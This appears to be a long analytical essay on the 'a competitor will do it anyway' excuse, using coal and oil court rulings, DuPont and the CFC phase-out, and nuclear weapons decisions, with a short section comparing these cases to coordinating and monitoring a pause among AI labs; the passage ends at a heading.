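When the US Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land to mining companies, approved four new coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, it concluded that refusing them would not reduce national emissions because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. The leases would extend the life of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008.

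Environmental groups sued, and in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) three Tenth Circuit judges ruled against the agency, calling its reasoning a "long logical leap". For s to equal 1, either the loss of so much coal would have to leave the price unchanged, or a higher price would have to push no power companies towards other fuels. The BLM had shown neither. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* quotes the court as saying that the theory of "perfect substitution" had "contradicted basic economic principles".

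The BLM had also undermined its own case by writing that Powder River coal was winning customers because it was cheaper, and that the coal replacing it would cost more and do more damage to the environment. It meant to show that Powder River coal was the lesser evil, but if the replacement costs more, some buyers will switch to gas or wind, so other coal cannot replace all the withheld coal.

The judges did not estimate s themselves, and the environmental groups had not offered the BLM any economic evidence of their own. The law requires agencies to examine the consequences of a decision, not to choose the cleanest option, so the court sent the study back for revision and left the leases in force. Mining had already begun on three of the four tracts. The assumption about substitution still mattered, because at a rate of 0.9, refusing the leases would have averted about 38 million tons of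 carbon dioxide a year.

Gloucester Resources wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, Australia. The state refused consent, mainly because the mine would clash with other uses of the land nearby. The company appealed, so a judge had to decide whether the mine should go ahead. Gloucester argued, among other things, that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from somewhere else.

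In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales dismissed an appeal over a proposed coal mine. He found no certainty that new mines abroad would replace the mine's coal, and held that a definite harm does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might do the same harm. Expert evidence on coal demand allowed him to reject the replacement defence, according to *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW.

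His reasoning required the company to prove that someone else would supply the coal. It left open how he would have answered a company that could name the rival and produce the contract. The replacement argument did not decide the case on its own, either. Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the refusal rested mainly on social and economic grounds. But other decision-makers took up the climate reasoning. In September 2019 the state's planning commission rejected a large coal mine at Bylong on similar grounds, as Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* records.

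### Counting the fuel that customers burn

Estimating how much harm a refusal averts requires counting the harm first. Surrey County Council in England approved an oil project without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Sarah Finch, acting for a local campaign group, challenged the decision, and in June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled the permission unlawful by three to two. Francis Taylor Building's *Supreme Court's Judgment in Finch* (2024) explains that the majority held these emissions to be indirect effects of extracting the oil, even though the oil had to be refined first and nobody could say where it would be burned.

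Finch is only indirect evidence about the "a competitor will" argument, because the appeal was about whether the assessment should include emissions from burning the oil, not how much oil rivals would supply. But a council that leaves out those emissions ignores most of the harm, so it never has to consider whether rivals would cause that harm anyway. After the ruling, councils can still approve an oil well, but they have to estimate those emissions first.

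The oil company Shell has had more success with the argument. In 2021, in a suit by the environmental group Milieudefensie, a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its group's net carbon dioxide emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) explains that the appeal court found Shell has a duty of care to reduce its emissions, but that the court could not impose a specific percentage.

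One reason was that climate science had not settled on a percentage by which an individual company should cut emissions. The other was that other traders could replace Shell, which resells a great deal of fuel that it buys from other producers. In Gerechtshof Den Haag (2024), the appeal judges reasoned that Shell could meet a target for its customers' emissions by giving up some of that resale business, and that other traders would then sell the same fuel to the same customers. The order might therefore not reduce emissions.

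The judges were probably right about resale. A trader who stops reselling oil does not withhold any, because the producer still pumps it and can easily find another middleman. For resale, s is therefore close to 1. Closing a well is different, because the lost oil raises the price and some consumers buy less. Selling the well to a rival withholds no oil, since the new owner pumps the same amount. Whether the excuse works for an oil company therefore depends on which part of its business it would give up.

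Shell is now using the argument more broadly. In Milieudefensie's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court, heard in May 2026, Shell argues in writing that a duty to cut would not affect emissions because other companies would bring the oil and gas to market, according to a Milieudefensie statement in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*. Shell also warns that a cut would seriously endanger energy supplies. Milieudefensie, Shell's opponent, calls this a contradiction. It is one if other companies would replace all the fuel, since customers would then have as much as before. Shell could say that rivals would replace most of the fuel and that losing the rest would still hurt. But emissions would then fall roughly in line with the missing fuel, so a more serious shortage would weaken the claim that cutting is useless.

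Milieudefensie expects an advisory opinion at the end of 2026 and a judgment in the first part of 2027. In April 2026 it began a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling new oil and gas fields. That is a better target, because new fields involve producing fuel rather than reselling it.

The newest ruling, by the Paris Judicial Court (2026) in June 2026, went against TotalEnergies. A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. The court held that the company's plan had to cover the emissions of customers who burn its oil and gas, which came to 335 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, citing the inherent link between producing oil and burning it. But it refused to order the production cuts that the plaintiffs wanted, 37% for oil and 25% for gas by 2030, because the law did not let it make the company's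 decisions, as Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (2026) reported. TotalEnergies announced in July that it would appeal, according to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026).

At the hearing, one of the company's lawyers said that TotalEnergies accounts for less than 2% of world production and that if it shut down, "global warming would still continue", Terra Daily reported. That is true, but it shows only that the company's share is small, and Glover's bandits could have said the same of a single bean. The lawyer needed to show that rivals would replace that share. If all 335 million tonnes came from fuel that the company extracts itself, which is probably too generous to the plaintiffs, and rivals replaced 60% of it, closing down would still avert 134 million tonnes a year, more than the highest estimate for Keystone XL.

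### Many producers and no finishing line

In this industry, the large number of producers best supports the excuse. Even a company as large as TotalEnergies supplies a small part of the market, and many others can produce more when the price rises. But the courts have mostly dealt with complete replacement, which having many producers does not guarantee, because suppliers still need a higher price before they open costlier wells and some consumers will not pay it.

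A company that leaves an oil field alone this year can usually develop it ten years later, and a rival that pumps sooner earns money sooner but gains no lasting hold over its competitors. An exception is a reservoir that lies under two owners' land, where each can drain the other's oil. Elsewhere, a company that says competition forces it to drill can point only to ordinary commercial losses. Shell argues that a duty to cut emissions would damage its competitive position because the duty would apply to Shell alone, and it may be right. But Shell also spent about $14 billion on a Canadian shale company in April 2026, as Milieudefensie pointed out in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*. An acquisition of that size looks more like a choice to expand than something Shell had to do to survive.

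The harm from fossil fuels also builds up slowly, with each tonne of carbon dioxide adding a little to the warming, whichever company sold the fuel. A delay before rivals replace withheld fuel therefore helps mainly if solar power, batteries or new climate laws reduce demand in the meantime, because some of the postponed oil may then never be sold.

Haste adds little to the danger of warming, which depends on the total amount of fuel that people burn. If two oil companies race to open a field, the climate suffers because they produce more oil or produce it earlier. A company that drills carelessly to save time can cause a blowout and ruin a coastline, and a careful one can prevent spills and methane leaks, but burning oil from either one releases about as much carbon dioxide.

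## CFCs: from fear of foreign competitors to an agreed phase-out

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also worried that foreign rivals would take any business they gave up, but within about fifteen years they had agreed to stop making them. General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and the American company DuPont sold them for decades as Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics.

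In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these chemicals down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and repeats the process, so it can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

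### A promise with no exception for competitors

DuPont had the most to lose. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Nineteen companies joined the industry's research panel on CFCs, but fewer than six of them were major producers.

DuPont officials promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", and did not add that rivals would have to stop too. At first the company argued that nobody had shown any danger. One of its vice presidents told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). The "a competitor will" argument admits the hazard, whereas DuPont denied it, and if there is no hazard it doesn't matter what competitors do.

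The scientific predictions did change. Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone, and in 1982 and 1983 it cut its estimate to between 2% and 4%. DuPont responded to the high estimate by helping to organise a lobby against new rules, and it stopped funding its research on substitutes after the low ones. If DuPont had only been waiting for better evidence, it would probably have continued that research.

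### What the aerosol ban cost

Spray cans were the largest use of CFCs when the warning came. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would stop using them. Its rivals could have taken the customers it was risking, but Menon and Gillette followed, and the companies advertised against products that still contained CFCs. The other propellants were also much cheaper. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched before US regulators banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978.

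Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also banned CFC aerosols, but most of Europe did not, and European chemical companies kept supplying the market there. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market. They were left with idle factories and could not raise prices faster than inflation for more than a decade.

American producers' share of the market fell mainly because Americans had stopped buying CFCs for spray cans. No European factory replaced those sales, and even European aerosols sold in the United States were free of CFCs after the ban. So the fall doesn't prove that a country acting alone only hands business to foreigners, though American producers could take it that way. According to DuPont's own 1986 account, world production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, then recovered because people were buying more refrigerators, car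 air conditioners and foam. The ban therefore averted a good deal of harm for about a decade, although it cost American firms money.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. Producers could object that further American rules would only move production abroad. DuPont made a mild form of this objection in its 1986 statement, writing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". Officials shared the concern. Pacific Northwest Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds, advised that American policy should protect the ozone layer without putting American industry at a disadvantage abroad.

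"A competitor will do it anyway" was a fairly good argument for a single CFC producer but a weaker one for a country. If DuPont had stopped alone in the early 1980s, its American rivals could have filled most of its orders from idle factories, so the substitution rate would have been close to 1. If the whole United States had stopped, replacement would have been harder, because CFCs cost a lot to ship relative to their price and producers therefore built their plants near their customers. Foreign factories could more easily have sent finished goods that already contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and cars, but the country could have controlled those imports.

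### DuPont asks for limits on everyone

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been thinning severely every spring. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, tested what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and Kevin Fay, who directed the lobby DuPont had helped organise, also expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted first.

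That September, DuPont announced that it would support a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if regulation or the market provided the incentive, which neither had yet done.

The incentive was missing because the new chemicals would be expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, which then cost between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. If a refrigerator needed a kilogram, the switch would add between about $5 and $16 to its cost. Hardly any buyer would have given up a refrigerator over that, but a chemical company that offered only the expensive product would have lost its customers to a rival still selling the cheap one. DuPont could therefore truthfully say that competition stopped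 it from switching alone. But losing those customers would not have ruined DuPont, because it also sold nylon, Lycra and many other products.

European producers feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they would accept only limits that left them some room to grow. DuPont would support the treaty only if American officials ensured that it gave the Europeans no competitive advantage.

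### How staying out stopped paying

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production by 2000. A limit on members alone could have driven factories to countries that had not signed, as the industry feared, so the negotiators added measures to prevent that.

The treaty limits both production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a member cannot meet its limits by closing its own factories and buying the same chemicals from abroad. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* also required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members had to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those from non-members too, and to stop subsidising exports of CFC-making equipment to those countries. A country that obeyed the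 limits without joining could be exempted.

Suppose a country's CFC makers earn 100 a year if they can sell freely to the whole world. If the country joins the phase-out, they earn 40, mostly from substitutes. If it stays out and members ban its exports, they can sell only to other countries that stayed out, so they earn 100 × (1 − m), where m is the share of the world market that has joined.

| Share of world market that has joined | Stay out, no trade ban | Stay out, trade ban | Join | Join, with aid worth 20 |
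|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Without the trade ban, a country always does best by staying out of the treaty. With the ban, it does best by joining once more than 60% of the market has joined, or more than 40% if new members receive aid. The treaty started above both thresholds because nearly all the countries that made or used large amounts of CFCs were original signatories. After that, each government could expect the others to join and had a reason to join too, as in an assurance game.

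The example leaves out the home market, which the trade ban did not touch. A populous developing country could refuse to join and sell CFCs to its own people, whose demand was growing quickly. Poorer countries also pointed out that the industrialised world used more than 80% of the chemicals and had caused the problem. The treaty therefore gave poorer countries easier limits at first. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). But they refused to make licensing of the new technology compulsory, which protected DuPont and the other large producers.

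Barrett reports that members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. Governments believed it because members had their own reason to carry it out. Keeping out an outsider's CFCs stopped production from moving abroad and undoing members' cuts. A conditional promise without such a threat has a poorer record. In 1992 the European Community offered to tax carbon and energy if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax.

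By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-destroying substances the protocol controls.

### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

Halving production did not commit DuPont to stopping. In February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Less than two weeks later an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some populated parts of the United States and Europe. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely but gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

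DuPont said it had followed the science, and the timing supports this. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. He and Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as the report came out, and senior managers accepted within a week. One DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. The company's analysis also showed that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if countries carried out the treaty in five years instead of ten.

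Critics argue that DuPont had found a better business in CFC substitutes. CFCs had earned poor profits since the late 1970s. The substitutes needed advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few firms could make them, and DuPont expected to be one of the best. Because the substitutes were much more expensive than CFCs, only governments could create a market for them. Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, accuses the chemical industry of planning all along to control the market for replacements. Smith (1998), writing on the ethics of DuPont's strategy, concludes that the company put shareholders first throughout. DuPont also preferred to end CFCs over twenty to thirty years, when the EPA wanted to do so within ten.

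Some people suspected that expiring patents had prompted the switch, but DuPont officials denied it. The new business also turned out worse than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, while electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

DuPont was probably willing to give up CFCs out of commercial interest, but the science explains the timing. The company had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s and had done little with them. It changed its policy in 1986, after the ozone hole had been discovered and American regulation looked possible, and decided to stop in 1988, days after the panel's report. By then stopping had become much cheaper for DuPont, because the treaty bound its competitors and it was already preparing to sell something else. These commercial motives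 make the decision less admirable, but they also mean that governments can use the method again without relying on a company's virtue.

Competition even began to push DuPont towards stopping. Its vice president for external affairs warned colleagues that other producers would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight CFC producers, including DuPont, also agreed to share the results of toxicity tests on one substitute while still competing to sell it.

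### Catching a cheat

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Developing countries were supposed to stop making it by 2010. The gas lasts about 50 years in the air, so scientists could calculate how fast its concentration should fall. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012. This meant annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production.

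The next year a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up air blowing from China. They attributed at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

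The cheats had the motive that had once worried DuPont, since a foam maker using the cheap banned gas could undercut those who obeyed the law. But they replaced very little of what the treaty had removed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, the world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, or about a million tonnes. The extra emissions were a little over 1% of that. Production must have been higher than emissions, because much of the new CFC-11 would have stayed trapped in the foam, but it was still a small fraction of the old industry's output. Monitoring took more than five years to expose the breach, and because the stations cover only part of the world, nobody could say for certain where the rest of the increase came from.

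### What AI shares with CFCs

CFCs were an unusually easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries, by so much that some influential states had reason to act alone. Barrett notes that ozone loss also harms every country. The companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make the replacements.

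As with CFCs, only a small number of companies make the most capable AI systems, few enough to meet in one room. That is probably the closest similarity, though it may not last if newcomers can copy the leaders cheaply. But DuPont could give up Freon and sell the same customers another refrigerant at a higher price. A lab that holds back its most capable model can offer only a weaker one, or the same one later after more testing, and customers may not wait. Some people also expect the first company that builds a far more capable AI to gain lasting power over its competitors, which no CFC maker thought winning the market would bring.

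Scientists also disagree much more about how dangerous advanced AI is than they did about CFCs by 1988. Even with CFCs, fourteen years passed between the first warning and DuPont's decision. The ozone layer can still recover because the damage builds up slowly, but an AI accident might not leave that much time to respond.

Monitoring would also be harder. The CFC treaty could rely partly on air samples, because a station in South Korea can detect CFCs from an undeclared factory in Shandong. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot tell from that which model the company is training or how carefully. A joint pause by AI labs would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres or some way to track the specialised chips.

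## Nuclear weapons: races run on mistaken beliefs about the rival

Of the historical cases, the nuclear arms race is closest to the AI race in its stakes. "If we don't, they will" was a stronger argument for governments building nuclear weapons than for companies making CFCs, because a hostile government with the only bomb could use it on its rivals, while a competing chemical company could take customers. But the argument still depended on what the rival was really doing. CFC makers knew roughly what their competitors were producing, whereas governments, working in secret, mostly had to guess, and the people who relied on the argument often guessed wrong.

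### Szilard's pact

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried for years that if a split nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject before Germany learned too much. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from letters, telegrams and interviews.

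Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February, saying he might later cable a request for secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable arrived for weeks, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

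Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and within days Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to ask the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing the Columbia papers. Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who came first but not print them, and that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

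The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because American newspapers had already heard about an experiment in Washington. Szilard answered the next day that this experiment concerned a harmless side effect, but the French decided to publish. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's history of the bomb, attributed the refusal to a single letter already in print. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot disliked scientific secrecy on principle, and his team needed the credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also expected the Germans to find out anyway, and thought a bomb was many years off.

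Most of this is the no-difference version of the argument, and it rested on a mistake about the competition. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the same question. In fact, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and by April it was holding back its papers while it waited for an answer from Paris.

The next French paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. A physicist in Britain warned his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. Both governments then started research programmes. Somebody would probably have published a similar result before long, but war began in September, so even a delay of months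 could have mattered.

A year later the physicists managed to keep a result secret. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and a senior colleague asked him not to publish. German physicists measured carbon wrongly, gave it up, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. By the summer of 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. No government took part. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Soviet physicists noticed the American silence, and some took it as a sign of a large secret project.

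### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began out of fear that Germany would build one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain, thought the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate (Miller 2005, *leaving manhatten project*, quoting Rotblat's own account). This is close to the lesser-evil version of the excuse, and it would be hard to name a rival that made that version more convincing. But his reasoning depended on the Germans making progress toward a bomb.

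At Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, Rotblat saw how long the Americans were taking, even with far greater resources, and concluded that the Germans were unlikely to finish first. He stayed in case they found a shortcut, according to an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical account. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Towards the end of that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before, and he asked to leave.

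Security officers responded with a file of allegations that he planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that its details were false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues never heard his argument from him while the work was going on. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

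*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide. The argument about Japan may have been good, but it has nothing to do with a competitor. Like an arms exporter who would sell even if no rival would, the scientists who stayed were no longer acting out of fear of a rival.

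Leaders of the project were already looking ahead to more powerful weapons. In September 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, recommended that after the war the government pursue fusion weapons "with vigor and diligence". Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, write that the project "had taken on a larger momentum" than the fear of Germany that started it. McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Roosevelt had given the bomb top priority out of a "false fear" of what Hitler was trying to do. Bundy was judging in hindsight, since nobody in Washington could have known in 1941 that the fear was false, although they could have known by the end of 1944.

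### The hydrogen bomb committee

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding more cheap fuel. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most atomic scientists had predicted that the Soviets would need four or five years, but nearly everyone in Washington was surprised, and some officials and scientists called for a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb.

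The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee about the hydrogen bomb. Eight members, chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that it would explode with hundreds of times the force of existing bombs. They all hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid it, and they all opposed an all-out effort at that moment. But they were not proposing to stop competing with the Soviets. The General Advisory Committee (1949) also recommended more fission material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to improve fission.

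They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. They wrote that if the Russians built the weapon, an American programme would not have deterred them, and that if the Russians used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They also hoped that the American example would limit "the totality of war". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that at a security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer confirmed that the six had opposed the programme itself and not only a crash effort, though he said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be permanent.

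Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the president invite other countries to join a conditional pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could perfect the bomb without a test that other countries could very probably detect from outside. If someone broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi accepted that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did.

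The Fermi–Rabi plan answers the competitor argument better than the majority's plan does. The majority's unilateral restraint depends on the rival following the example, and Bundy complained that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect that. Under the Fermi–Rabi pledge, each country could hold back while watching the other, and would find out about cheating before the cheater had a usable arsenal.

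### Truman's seven minutes

The commissioners split three to two against the Super, so President Truman sought advice from the secretaries of state and defence and from the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, persuaded Truman by arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that an American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere".

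On 31 January 1950 the three brought Truman their recommendation to go ahead. According to an aide to the secretary of state, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes. In his public announcement, he said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

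The Joint Chiefs had combined the no-difference and compulsion versions of the excuse, and they were largely right about the first. Bundy found no evidence that Stalin's government ever hesitated over its own hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas were behind the first Soviet designs, later rejected the idea that Stalin would have responded to American restraint with restraint of his own. But Truman had asked whether the Russians could build one. The answer didn't settle whether they would agree not to, and neither government ever asked the other if it would.

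Days after the announcement, the Federation of American Scientists made the reverse argument, warning that if Americans made hydrogen bombs, the Russians would certainly build them too. Each government could therefore point to the other's programme as the reason for its own.

### What waiting would have cost

The United States tested the first large hydrogen device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times the force of the first atomic bombs. On 12 August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, concluded that the Soviets had been less than a year behind and that Truman had decided to develop it just in time.

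In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, compared the two programmes test by test and disagreed. He pointed out that the Soviet bomb of 1953 was not a true hydrogen bomb. It was probably less powerful than the biggest American fission bomb, tested the previous November, and its design could not be made much more powerful. The Soviets did not test a bomb comparable to the American hydrogen bombs until 23 November 1955, three years after the American Mike test.

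York then asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. He assumed the United States would have started a crash programme as soon as it detected the 1953 test.

| | First large American hydrogen bomb | First large Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
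| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Americans finish between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought a gap of a few months at that stage would not matter, because going from a first test to a large number of weapons takes years and the United States had more factories. It also had about 3,000 fission bombs in 1955, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

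York expected the Soviets to take longer in the more probable case because they would have had no Mike test to learn from. They learned from the explosion that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, had wanted to delay the test partly for that reason, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Soviet scientists later said that they bungled their analysis of the fallout, so the clues may not have helped, but knowing that such a design was possible probably did. If York is right, the American programme brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, and the race caused that part of the danger.

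York's reconstruction has weak points. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the key idea for the American design while the laboratory was preparing an experiment planned in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without that work they might have had the idea later, and York assumes that a programme begun in 1953 would have found it at least as quickly. He argues that better computers and continuing work on boosted bombs would have helped, which is reasonable but can't be checked. Truman also had to decide without knowing how fast the Soviets would go.

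Bundy accepted York's technical case but not his political one. He wrote that no president could have refused to build the weapon without suffering the heaviest political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to get there first. He thought Truman made the right choice between the two options he had. In this argument, Truman was compelled more by American voters and senators than by Soviet bombs. Protecting a politician's career is a poor reason to build such a weapon, although a president who expected his successor to build it anyway could add that sacrificing his career would achieve nothing.

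Bundy's main complaint was that nobody offered Truman a third option, which was to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Such a ban was close to the Fermi–Rabi pledge and would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea. The committee's members kept their advice secret, as they had been told to, while supporters of the Super lobbied Congress and the Pentagon. George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not have judged how safe it would be to wait. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate began.

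Bundy was right to doubt that Stalin would have readily accepted a ban. York thought there was much less than an even chance of the best outcome, in which the bomb was delayed until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and the two agreed on limits. But the Americans would have lost little if Stalin had refused, because they could have continued the theoretical work while they waited for an answer. Truman sincerely distrusted the Soviets, but he had not tried everything short of building the bomb.

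### The missile gap

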